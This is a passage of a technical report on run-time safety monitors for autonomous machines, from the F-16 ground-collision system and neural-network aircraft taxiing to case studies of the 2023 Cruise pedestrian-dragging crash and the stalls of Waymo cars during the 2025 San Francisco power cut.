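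### Why the main controller doesn't matter

The same safety argument applies to either method. The machine starts in the safe set. At each check, the monitor lets a command through only if the machine will still be in the set at the next check. Otherwise, the fallback acts or the filter supplies a corrected command, either of which is designed to keep the machine in the set. The same reasoning then applies from the next check.

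The safety argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it applies whether the controller is excellent, faulty or hostile. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, relies on this to let outsiders run their own programs on its small wheeled robots. Checking every program in advance would take too long, so a filter stops the robots from colliding, whatever the programs tell them to do.

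The safe set has to allow for whatever the main controller does during the delay. The 59 metres in the table assume that the car holds its speed until the brakes act. If a faulty controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the 0.1-second delay, the car needs just over 60 metres. With a person's delay of 1.5 seconds, it needs about 123 metres instead of 101. This is another reason to keep the delay short.

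The model behind the guarantee may also be wrong. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs about 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s, even without a delay. A monitor designed for a dry road does not brake until the wall is 59 metres away, so the car hits it at about 18 m/s. Engineers can add a disturbance to the model and require the barrier condition to hold for its worst value. But a monitor designed for a wet road will intervene about 34 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one, and drivers may come to dislike it, as pilots would dislike false fly-ups.

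The guarantee also doesn't cover rules that the monitor was never given. An F-16 that pulls up to avoid the ground, for example, could fly into the path of another aircraft. Engineers have developed a combined system that checks recovery manoeuvres against both dangers, but combining them greatly increased cost and development time. Another approach keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most critical danger first, but it may have to break one rule to obey another, such as by leaving permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

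Sometimes the monitor has no safe fallback to switch to. An F-16 attached to a tanker aircraft cannot suddenly roll and pull up, so Auto GCAS stays inactive. A machine can also end up outside the safe set because its surroundings change, as when the pedestrian in the first section steps out from behind the van. To prevent this, engineers would have to define the safe set as if someone might be standing behind the van, so that the monitor would slow the car before anyone appeared.

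The argument also depends on the monitor having the correct state. Desai and colleagues assume accurate position readings, known, stationary obstacles, and no wind. The F-16 comes closer to these conditions than most machines because its map of the ground changes very little and it can check its navigation data for missing or implausible values. When the data fail those checks, Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control. A learned component that reads camera images can give a wrong but plausible position, and a monitor that uses it will calculate the wrong distance to the edge of the safe set.

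## An aircraft steered by a neural network: monitoring a learned component

Auto GCAS works from position data that are nearly always right. The aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace has worked on a harder case, in which the position comes from a neural network. As an aircraft taxis along a runway, the network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and a controller steers by that estimate. If the estimate is five metres out, even a working controller will steer the aircraft five metres to one side. Collins did the work with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, using a Boeing test platform called Deep Taxi. The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

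Aviation's usual method of approving software does not suit such a network. Developers must show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. To find unintended functions, they run tests based on the requirements and check for code that the tests never reached. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) points out that a network passes this check too easily, because almost any test runs all of its code. The network's individual weights also don't correspond to requirements. An earlier talk, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), therefore proposes accepting that the network may behave in unintended ways and preventing that behavior from affecting the aircraft's safety.

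The design follows a published pattern from the standards body ASTM, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), usually called F3269. According to NASA slides, the standard grew out of the agency's own work on run-time assurance, which also covered ground-collision avoidance. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, explains that engineers treat the network's output as untrustworthy even when its inputs are sound. The rest of the design is the Simplex arrangement from the previous section, with the network as the main controller.

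The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes run-time assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for a complex function. Here, it is an alternative only for the network, because the monitor and the fallback still need assurance before release.

### The monitors on the taxiing aircraft

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
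|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's movement from satellite speed measurements | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up accelerations | When the other two are unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | When deciding whether to resume after slowing or stopping |

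A selector continually picks the position monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to carry on as normal, slow down or halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Collins generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

The fallback only changes the aircraft's speed, since nothing else on board takes over the steering. But an aircraft stopped on a runway blocks others, so one of the design's aims was to avoid unnecessary stops. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty. It also shortens the distance needed to stop. If the aircraft brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s with its nose pointing 5 degrees off the runway's direction, it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts about 2.2 metres sideways. From 5 m/s, it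 needs just over 6 metres and drifts about half a metre.

To test the system, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One had been trained only on morning images, and they ran it at 4 p.m. Another had been trained only on afternoon images, and they ran it at noon. Cofer reports that in both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the parts work together, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate. The engineers also chose a defect that shows up as drift across the runway, which is what the position monitors measure.

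The defect was realistic, though. He and Schumann, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, analysed a similar taxiing system in a flight simulator. Its network had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. The system steered well until about 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway in front of the camera and the system effectively stopped working. Engineers could find this hazard before release by running the simulator at different times of day. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* likewise describes searching for failures in Boeing's experimental taxiing system and retraining the network at design time.

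### Judging an estimate without the true answer

The monitor on the taxiing aircraft has to check whether the network has correctly estimated the aircraft's position relative to the centre line, whereas Auto GCAS does not have to check whether the pilot has seen the ground. The monitor could compare the network's estimate with the true position, but if the aircraft had a completely reliable source for its true position, it could steer by that without the network.

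A monitor can be much less accurate than the network and still be useful. A typical large runway is about 45 metres wide. An estimate that may be off by 5 metres is too rough for following the centre line, but it is enough to establish that an aircraft apparently 8 metres from the centre is still on the runway, or that one apparently 20 metres from it may not be.

Even this modest accuracy can be difficult to maintain. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the error in the inertial monitor's position after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.01 × *t*², or half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor is therefore useful only for short periods, and it needs a good starting position from GPS or computer vision. GPS drifts more slowly, and the system corrects it with the computer-vision estimate. These corrections make each monitor more accurate, but they also allow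 errors to spread between monitors. If the vision software misidentifies a tyre mark as the centre line, the error can pass into the GPS position and from there into the inertial one. The vision monitor and the network also both depend on camera images, so glare could cause errors in both.

Checking a plan is easier than checking perception. In the collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer described in 2023, a neural network proposed a route round another aircraft and a conventional planner proposed a second one. The run-time system predicted both routes and checked which kept enough distance from the other aircraft. That aircraft broadcast its position, so the monitor did not have to recognise it in an image. Such a planning network is also small enough to analyse mathematically. Analysis of Boeing's network showed that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in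 the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Networks that process camera images cannot yet be analysed this way, because they are huge and it is hard to specify what they should do.

### Checking a rule about time

One way to watch a network is to write rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things may change over time. He and Schumann wrote about 30 such rules. One of them applies when the aircraft is already well to the right of the centre line and is still pointing to the right. This must not go on for more than 10 seconds:

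¬□₁₀ₛ(*e* > *θ* ∧ *ψ* > 0)

Here *e* is the distance to the right of the centre line, *θ* a limit on it, and *ψ* the angle by which the nose points to the right. The box means "throughout the last 10 seconds", and the sign in front of it means "not". Checking the rule takes little more than a counter:

1. Once a second, the monitor reads *e* and *ψ*.
2. If *e* is over the limit and *ψ* is positive, it adds one to the counter. Otherwise it sets the counter back to zero.
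3. If the counter goes past ten, it reports a violation, and the system switches to another network or to the fallback.

The rule allows ten seconds because a network's estimates fluctuate, and reacting to every fluctuation would raise too many false alarms. The aircraft can drift in that time. At 5 m/s, it moves 2.6 metres sideways if its nose is 3 degrees off and 8.7 metres if it is 10 degrees off. The rule therefore needs a second one that limits the angle, which He and Schumann include.

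A more serious weakness of this rule is that *e* and *ψ* are the network's own outputs. If the network keeps estimating that the aircraft is on the centre line while the aircraft rolls towards the grass, the counter never starts. Other rules help a little by requiring that the outputs neither freeze nor jump about, and that the navigation system confirm the aircraft is moving down the runway. A network whose estimates are wrong but change smoothly could still satisfy all of these. The rule would be much stronger if it used GPS position, as the Collins monitors do.

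*Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) extends temporal rules to predictions. Each rule pairs a condition on the past with a requirement on the future. For example, if the aircraft has been right of the centre line for five seconds, every path the controller considers must bring it back within ten. The monitor discards the paths that break the rule before the controller chooses among them. Ulus's software needs tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. At 100 nanoseconds, checking one rule on 2,000 paths of 300 points each would take 60 milliseconds, which would be fine for a taxiing aircraft but rather slow for a car that needs to brake. The predictions come from outside the monitor, which can't correct them if they are too optimistic.

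### Detecting images unlike the training data

He and Schumann's answer to the afternoon shadow was a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. A clock is a poor measure of shadows, which depend on the season and the clouds. A detector for unfamiliar inputs looks at the image instead. A common method goes like this:

1. Before release, engineers reduce each training image to a short list of numbers, *z*. These may be simple properties such as brightness and contrast, or the activity of the network's inner layers.
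2. They calculate the average list, *μ*, and the covariance matrix, *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together.
3. In operation, the detector reduces every new image in the same way and calculates its distance *D* from the average:

   *D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*z* − *μ*)

4. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the detector reports the image as unfamiliar.

With brightness alone, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training images have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 140 has a distance of 4. With a threshold of 3, the detector would flag that image, along with about one in 370 ordinary ones if brightness follows a bell curve. The covariance matters when there are several numbers, because dark images and images with sharp shadows may each be common in the training data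 while dark images with sharp shadows are not.

Cofer's 2023 list of tools includes a more refined method called SCOD. Roughly, it measures how much the network's output for a new image depends on aspects of the network that the training data barely constrained.

A network can still be right about an unfamiliar image. He and Schumann simulated a speck of dirt on the lens and found that one of their two networks coped well with the speck in most positions but failed when it covered certain parts of the image. The other network was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor therefore switches networks only when the dirt is in one of the bad places, which a simple distance measure could not have identified. A network can also be wrong about an image that looks ordinary, and missing such an error is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. This may be why Collins used its confidence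 monitor to help the aircraft resume after an intervention and relied on the position monitors to stop it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that perception components report "unknown" when their uncertainty is too high, so that the software that uses their output does not treat a guess as a fact. This seems sensible, provided that the network's uncertainty rises when its output is wrong.

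### Estimating confidence in the assumptions

The first section described how Ruchkin and colleagues would monitor each assumption behind the proof for an underwater vehicle and combine the results with a logical formula. Most of the work comes before the vehicle enters the water:

1. The engineers list every assumption that the proof relies on.
2. For each one, they work out when its failure could lead to an accident, which gives them the formula.
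3. They build a monitor for each component. It gives a verdict on the component's assumptions and a probability that the verdict is right. For the vehicle's movement, it can compare recent commands with what the vehicle then did.
4. In operation, the system combines the probabilities according to the formula.

The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that an assumption to which the monitor gives 90% holds about nine times in ten. To combine them usefully, engineers also need to know how often the assumptions fail together. Suppose three assumptions must all hold, and the monitors give each of them 95%. If they fail independently, the chance that all three hold is 86%. But murky water can upset several at once, in which case the chance could be as high as 95%. In the worst case, where they never fail together, it is 85%. With ten assumptions, the possible range widens to between 50%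 and 95%.

Ruchkin and colleagues proposed this in 2021 without reporting measurements. They also left open how the vehicle should react when confidence falls. The vehicle would have to identify the cause, because murky water and a strong current require different responses.

### Twenty-nine failures out of 31

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) measured how many failures a monitor catches. They tested a framework called FAME on a pedestrian detector, the neural network YOLOv4, in the driving simulator CARLA. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A program turned the rule into a monitor that used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needed.

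The tests covered 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult runs, the detector failed to meet the safety requirement without signalling it. The monitor caught 29 of these silent failures, or 93.5%. In one of them, low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and a pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output for 12 frames. The monitor flagged the error without needing the true answer, because a person close by cannot disappear without leaving the area.

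With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The monitor was also checking for breaches of a requirement that its designers had written down, which is an easier test than looking for dangers in general. One of the 29 detected failures was a three-frame dip in the detector's confidence score for a pedestrian behind a mailbox, though the detector never stopped detecting the pedestrian. Yang and Wang measured detection, which does not show that a car would have stopped in time.

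In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so a rule about objects classified as pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. This works in a simulator, which records what every object really is. A car on the road has no such record, so the new rule could help engineers test and retrain the detector, but it could not run as a monitor without another source of that information, such as a second sensor.

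### When most alarms are false

Suppose that one camera frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 93.5% of the dangerous frames and 1% of the harmless ones. The 93.5% comes from Yang and Wang, who counted runs rather than frames, and the other numbers are invented. A million frames contain 100 dangerous ones, of which the monitor flags about 94. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true.

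In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous frames, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*pd*/[*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Better detection would hardly make the alarms more reliable. Even if the monitor caught every dangerous frame, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,700.

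Yang and Wang had no false alarms in their 100 ordinary runs, from which they calculate that the true rate is at most 3.6% of runs. That is encouraging for a first test, but at the upper limit a car would stop for no reason on one trip in 28, which would make it unusable. The figure also excludes the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met its requirement, where false alarms would be more likely than on a clear day.

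Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system acts. This helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, because glare that upsets one frame will usually upset the next ten as well. With independent false alarms, a 1% rate would produce three in a row only about once in a million frames, or a little less than once a day at ten frames a second. Waiting for more frames also delays the response to a real danger. Designers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. The Collins system can slow the aircraft on weak evidence and keep the full stop for strong evidence, which is probably the most useful idea in its design for other vehicles.

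Responding to a false alarm can be dangerous. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes an example from American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in May 1997. The software behind the cockpit displays treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the system. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' instruments while they were struggling to recover control. Extreme readings are more likely than ordinary ones to be errors, but a working sensor can also produce them in an emergency.

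### Hazards that nobody thought to check

The missed pedestrians illustrate a general objection to run-time monitors. A monitor checks only what its designers thought of, so if they overlooked a hazard when building the system, they will probably overlook it when writing the monitor. Adding a second monitor to check the first does not help, because the same people would have to think of what it should check. Yang and Wang accept that FAME cannot protect against "unknown unknowns" that no rule covers.

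As the first section argued, a monitor need not recognise the cause of a failure if it can check the outcome. A taxiing aircraft may drift because of a shadow, a patch of snow, a damaged lens or a fault in the network that nobody will ever understand. In each case, a GPS monitor can detect that the aircraft has moved away from the centre line. Fairly few conditions must hold for the aircraft to be safe, even though it can go wrong in countless ways.

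Rushby gives an example in which this would have mattered. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the healthier one was in charge. Both had known faults. The one in charge computed the right commands but could not send them. The backup stayed off because the computers indicated that they had not both failed. Monitoring the computers against their detailed requirements would not have caught the problem, because the requirements themselves were wrong. A check that the pumps ran at least once an hour, or that the tanks feeding the engines held a minimum amount of fuel, would have raised an alarm whatever the cause.

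Monitoring the outcome works only if it is visible early enough. An aircraft drifts for several seconds before it leaves the runway, and fuel runs down over hours. But when a detector mistakes a pedestrian for a statue, the first visible outcome might be the collision. Designers then have to check something earlier in the chain, such as an assumption, which they may not be able to observe. Rushby gives the example of a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, in August 2005. Its software assumed that no more than one accelerometer would be faulty when a navigation unit restarted, but two were, and the autopilot responded wildly to essentially random readings. Designers could not simply have added a monitor for this assumption, because a monitor cannot always detect a faulty sensor.

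Where a direct check is impossible, Rushby suggests recording how the software behaves during testing and raising an alarm when it behaves differently in service. This requires no list of causes or outcomes. But unusual behaviour may only mean that the tests left something out, so it is often better to log such an alarm than to act on it. Engineers can then learn from the logs which situations they should have tested.

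*Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) describes a more systematic way to decide what to check. Engineers replace the network in their model with a worst-case stand-in, then calculate what conditions the network's outputs must satisfy for the whole system to remain safe. The monitor checks those conditions. This way, engineers don't have to guess how the network might fail, but they still need a good model of the rest of the system.

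### Certifying a system while it runs

Rushby's larger proposal is to move part of certification itself into operation. Certification is a judgement, normally made before release, that using a system will not create unacceptable risks. Rushby would write the argument for it as a theorem:

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

This means that if the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold, the design *S* satisfies the requirement *R*. Before release, engineers can prove the theorem and confirm some of the assumptions, leaving the others to monitors. If a monitor finds that an assumption has failed, the theorem no longer guarantees *R*, and the system can record the failure, check for further problems or start a recovery. The confidence estimates of Ruchkin and colleagues are a later refinement that uses probabilities instead of a yes or no.

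Rushby would keep the usual checks. He argues that they already work so well for aircraft that accidents seldom happen under the conditions designers expected, so the remaining problem is unexpected conditions. That was a fair description of airliners in 2008, but it is less true of a network that fails when the sun's position changes. Assurance for such a network has to depend much more on run-time certification.

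### Checking the monitor

Because so much depends on the monitor, someone has to verify that it is correct. Goodloe, in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, lists what can go wrong with one. The data it needs may not be available on board, a problem that Goodloe says often causes long delays and sometimes stops a project. A monitor that samples data at intervals may miss a change between samples. A monitor may also fail from the same cause as the system it watches, or slow that system down. Several monitors may react to one event in conflicting ways.

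A monitor can also be wrong because its code mistranslates a correct rule. NASA engineers write monitors in a language called Copilot, and a compiler turns them into the C code that runs on the vehicle. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the Copilot and C versions raise the same alarms at the same moments and that neither crashes unless the other does. The proof relies on the fact that if the two versions' states correspond at one step, and every possible input takes corresponding states to corresponding states, they correspond at every later step.

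The tool took just under a year to build and found several bugs in the compiler. One bug made a function return 1 for the number zero when it should have returned 0. Such a proof ends this part of the regress, and it is possible because monitors are simple. The C code that Copilot produces contains no loops and uses a fixed amount of memory. Nobody could produce such a proof for the network that reads the camera images.

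The proof cannot establish that the rule was the right one. In Goodloe's example, an engineer might turn "do not hit a pedestrian" into a rule to keep five metres from any object in the vehicle's path. That rule is precise, but it may not be what the safety expert meant. To catch such errors, Goodloe's group proves that a rule has simple properties that any correct rule should have. Their rule for keeping two aircraft apart, for instance, must give the same answer if the two aircraft swap places in the calculation.

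The paper by Ruchkin and colleagues shows how easily a rule can be written incorrectly. Its text correctly explains that missed obstacles matter when the detector reports nothing and false detections matter when it reports an obstacle, but the formula below swaps the two. A monitor built from this formula would check for false detections when there were no detections, and would ignore missed obstacles at the only time when the detector could be missing one. Scott and colleagues' tool would prove that the C code implements the formula correctly, even though the formula is wrong. A check of Goodloe's kind would probably find the mistake, if somebody thought to ask whether a missed obstacle ever lowers the monitor's confidence.

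## Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco power cut: when stopping or pulling over does harm

Even a correct monitor only decides when to switch to the fallback, so the fallback itself has to be safe wherever the vehicle is. An F-16 about to hit the ground can nearly always pull up, because the air above it is nearly always empty. A road vehicle has no fallback that is as reliably safe, since braking, stopping in its lane or pulling over can each injure someone or block the road.

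### The hazards of stopping

If a car brakes hard at 30 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, that driver needs a gap of about 20 metres to avoid a collision, and many drivers leave less. The robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors controlled, recalled its software in 2024 because its cars might brake unexpectedly. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* says this may increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

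A car that stops in its lane is a nuisance on a quiet street, but it is dangerous just past a freeway bend and can delay fire engines outside a fire station. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep driving, perhaps across a cycle lane, when there is reason to doubt its sensors or software.

The risk that remains once the car has stopped may not be minimal, as Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The term "minimal risk condition" therefore makes the choice seem easier than it is.

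Cruise chose its fallback for a malfunction according to how much the car could still do:

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | Reduced performance | Pulls over at the side of the road |
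| 4 | Main driving system partly lost, backup in use | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Main driving system lost | Stops quickly in its lane |

This scheme ranks the car's own faults. After a collision, a separate part of the software determined whether the car pulled over or stayed put, based on its estimate of what the car had hit.

### The crash on 2 October 2023

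At about 9:29 p.m., an unoccupied Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing Market Street in San Francisco side by side. A pedestrian had entered the far crosswalk against the signal, walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan. The fullest account of the next few seconds is in a review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent and filed, in redacted form, with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

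| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
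| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It added that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. At that moment, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it later hit her, and it needed less than 7 metres to stop. The software had checked only whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the car's path, not whether they might hit each other.

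### Why the car pulled over

After detecting a collision, the software chose a response based on the type of object, the part of the car that had hit it and the likely severity. The software had been losing track of the pedestrian since the Nissan hit her, but the object type was not the problem, because the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person.

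The software misjudged where the car had hit the pedestrian. It located the impact using her last tracked position before contact. By then she was so low and so close to the car that its lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software rated a side impact as less severe and set the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

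The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere further to pull over. But its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. If the car had identified the impact location correctly, or if the map had been right, it would probably have stayed where it was.

The car had better evidence from a camera on its left side, which showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. A check for malfunctions found that the left rear wheel had not turned in step with the others and ended the dragging, but only after about four seconds. Without that check, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

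Remote assistance could not have prevented this, because the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and that it not move at all until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath it. Waiting for remote assistance might not have been enough alone, because the remote team described the event as a "minor collision" even though one assistant reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Requiring the car to locate everyone first would have kept it still by default. That is the better choice when the evidence is this poor, because blocking a lane unnecessarily for a few minutes does much less harm than driving with somebody under the car.

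Cruise had a reason to clear the lane quickly. At a meeting of the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) in August 2023, San Francisco officials warned that driverless cars were increasingly interfering with emergency crews, and the regulator asked how often the cars had stopped unexpectedly. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have influenced the design, though there is no direct evidence of this.

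### What the recall changed

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the defect could make a car pull over when it should stay put after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it. The recall covered the collision-detection software in 950 driving systems. Cruise stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not explain how the new software locates an impact. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars. It had stopped its driverless fleet on 26 October and promised to update those cars before returning them to service.

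Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first meetings with California's DMV and the federal regulator NHTSA. It relied instead on a video, which officials may not have seen properly because of connection problems. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The law firm that investigated for Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to mislead them.

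### The power cut of 20 December 2025

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was in 2023 instead of pulling over. Two years later, hundreds of Waymo cars caused a different kind of harm by stopping in place during the San Francisco power cut.

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

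Waymo (2026) gave the regulator a more detailed account. It detected dark signals as early as noon without notable difficulty, but at about 5 p.m. requests from its cars rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections waiting for answers. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or recalling them to the depot. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

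Waymo says that some of those stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage offers limited reassurance because it would include a car that blocked a street for half an hour before driving off. The company had at first refused to disclose the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It has not told the city how long the stops lasted or where they happened.

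*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency believes many incidents went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency.

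Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Refusing new passengers did not move the cars already on the streets.

### Why the requests piled up

Suppose each car normally asks for help once an hour and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. If all 829 cars were out at once, they would keep about seven assistants busy on average. If the requests were independent, the cars would almost never need more than 20 assistants at the same time. Waymo has about 70 on duty for its whole fleet, which would seem plenty.

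Now suppose that the lights fail and each car needs an answer after every two minutes of driving. Seventy assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every six minutes. In that time the car drives for two minutes, waits in the road for three and a half, and has an assistant working on its request for the remaining half minute.

In general, with *N* cars, *c* assistants, *s* minutes per request and *d* minutes of driving between requests, the average wait once all the assistants are busy is

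*Ns*/*c* − *d* − *s*

Doubling the number of assistants would cut the wait to about half a minute, but most of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Doubling the fleet instead would raise the wait to more than nine minutes. These request rates and times are invented, but they illustrate how a rule that works for a small fleet can fail for a larger one even if each car behaves the same way.

Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, the usual way to get a stalled car cleared, was least available when the most cars were stuck. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests for remote assistance.

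Lost connections could also strand a fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo blames the backlog for the delays, but in an earthquake the cars might be unable to reach an assistant at all.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives cars there more information, so they send fewer of the confirmation requests that caused the backlog. But the cars also cross more intersections without a human check, and a wrongly marked area could mislead every car in it. For example, if an area is still marked after the power returns, a car could mistake a working signal hidden behind a truck for a dark one.

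Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars out (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

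The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). Three days later, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). A company can order such a car to leave within two minutes, but the car cannot move with a dead battery. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Marking blackout areas does not help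 with dead batteries or flooded streets.

### Could tests have found these failures?

Ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the Cruise defect. Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 5% to 40%.

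A staged test would have been much quicker. Engineers could have laid a dummy in front of a car on a track, let the car hit it, and checked that the car did not move again. They could have repeated the test in simulation with the dummy in other positions and with deliberate errors in the map. The simulator would have had to reproduce the lidars' blind area near the bumper, because software that received the dummy's true position would have passed.

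According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was improbable, but a person can end up on the ground in front of a car in many ways, including a fall. After the crash, Cruise needed about three weeks of simulation and searches through old driving data to assess whether the problem could recur. It could have done similar work earlier if someone had asked what the car would do with a person under its bumper. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so this looks like a missing requirement, the second of the three versions in the first section.

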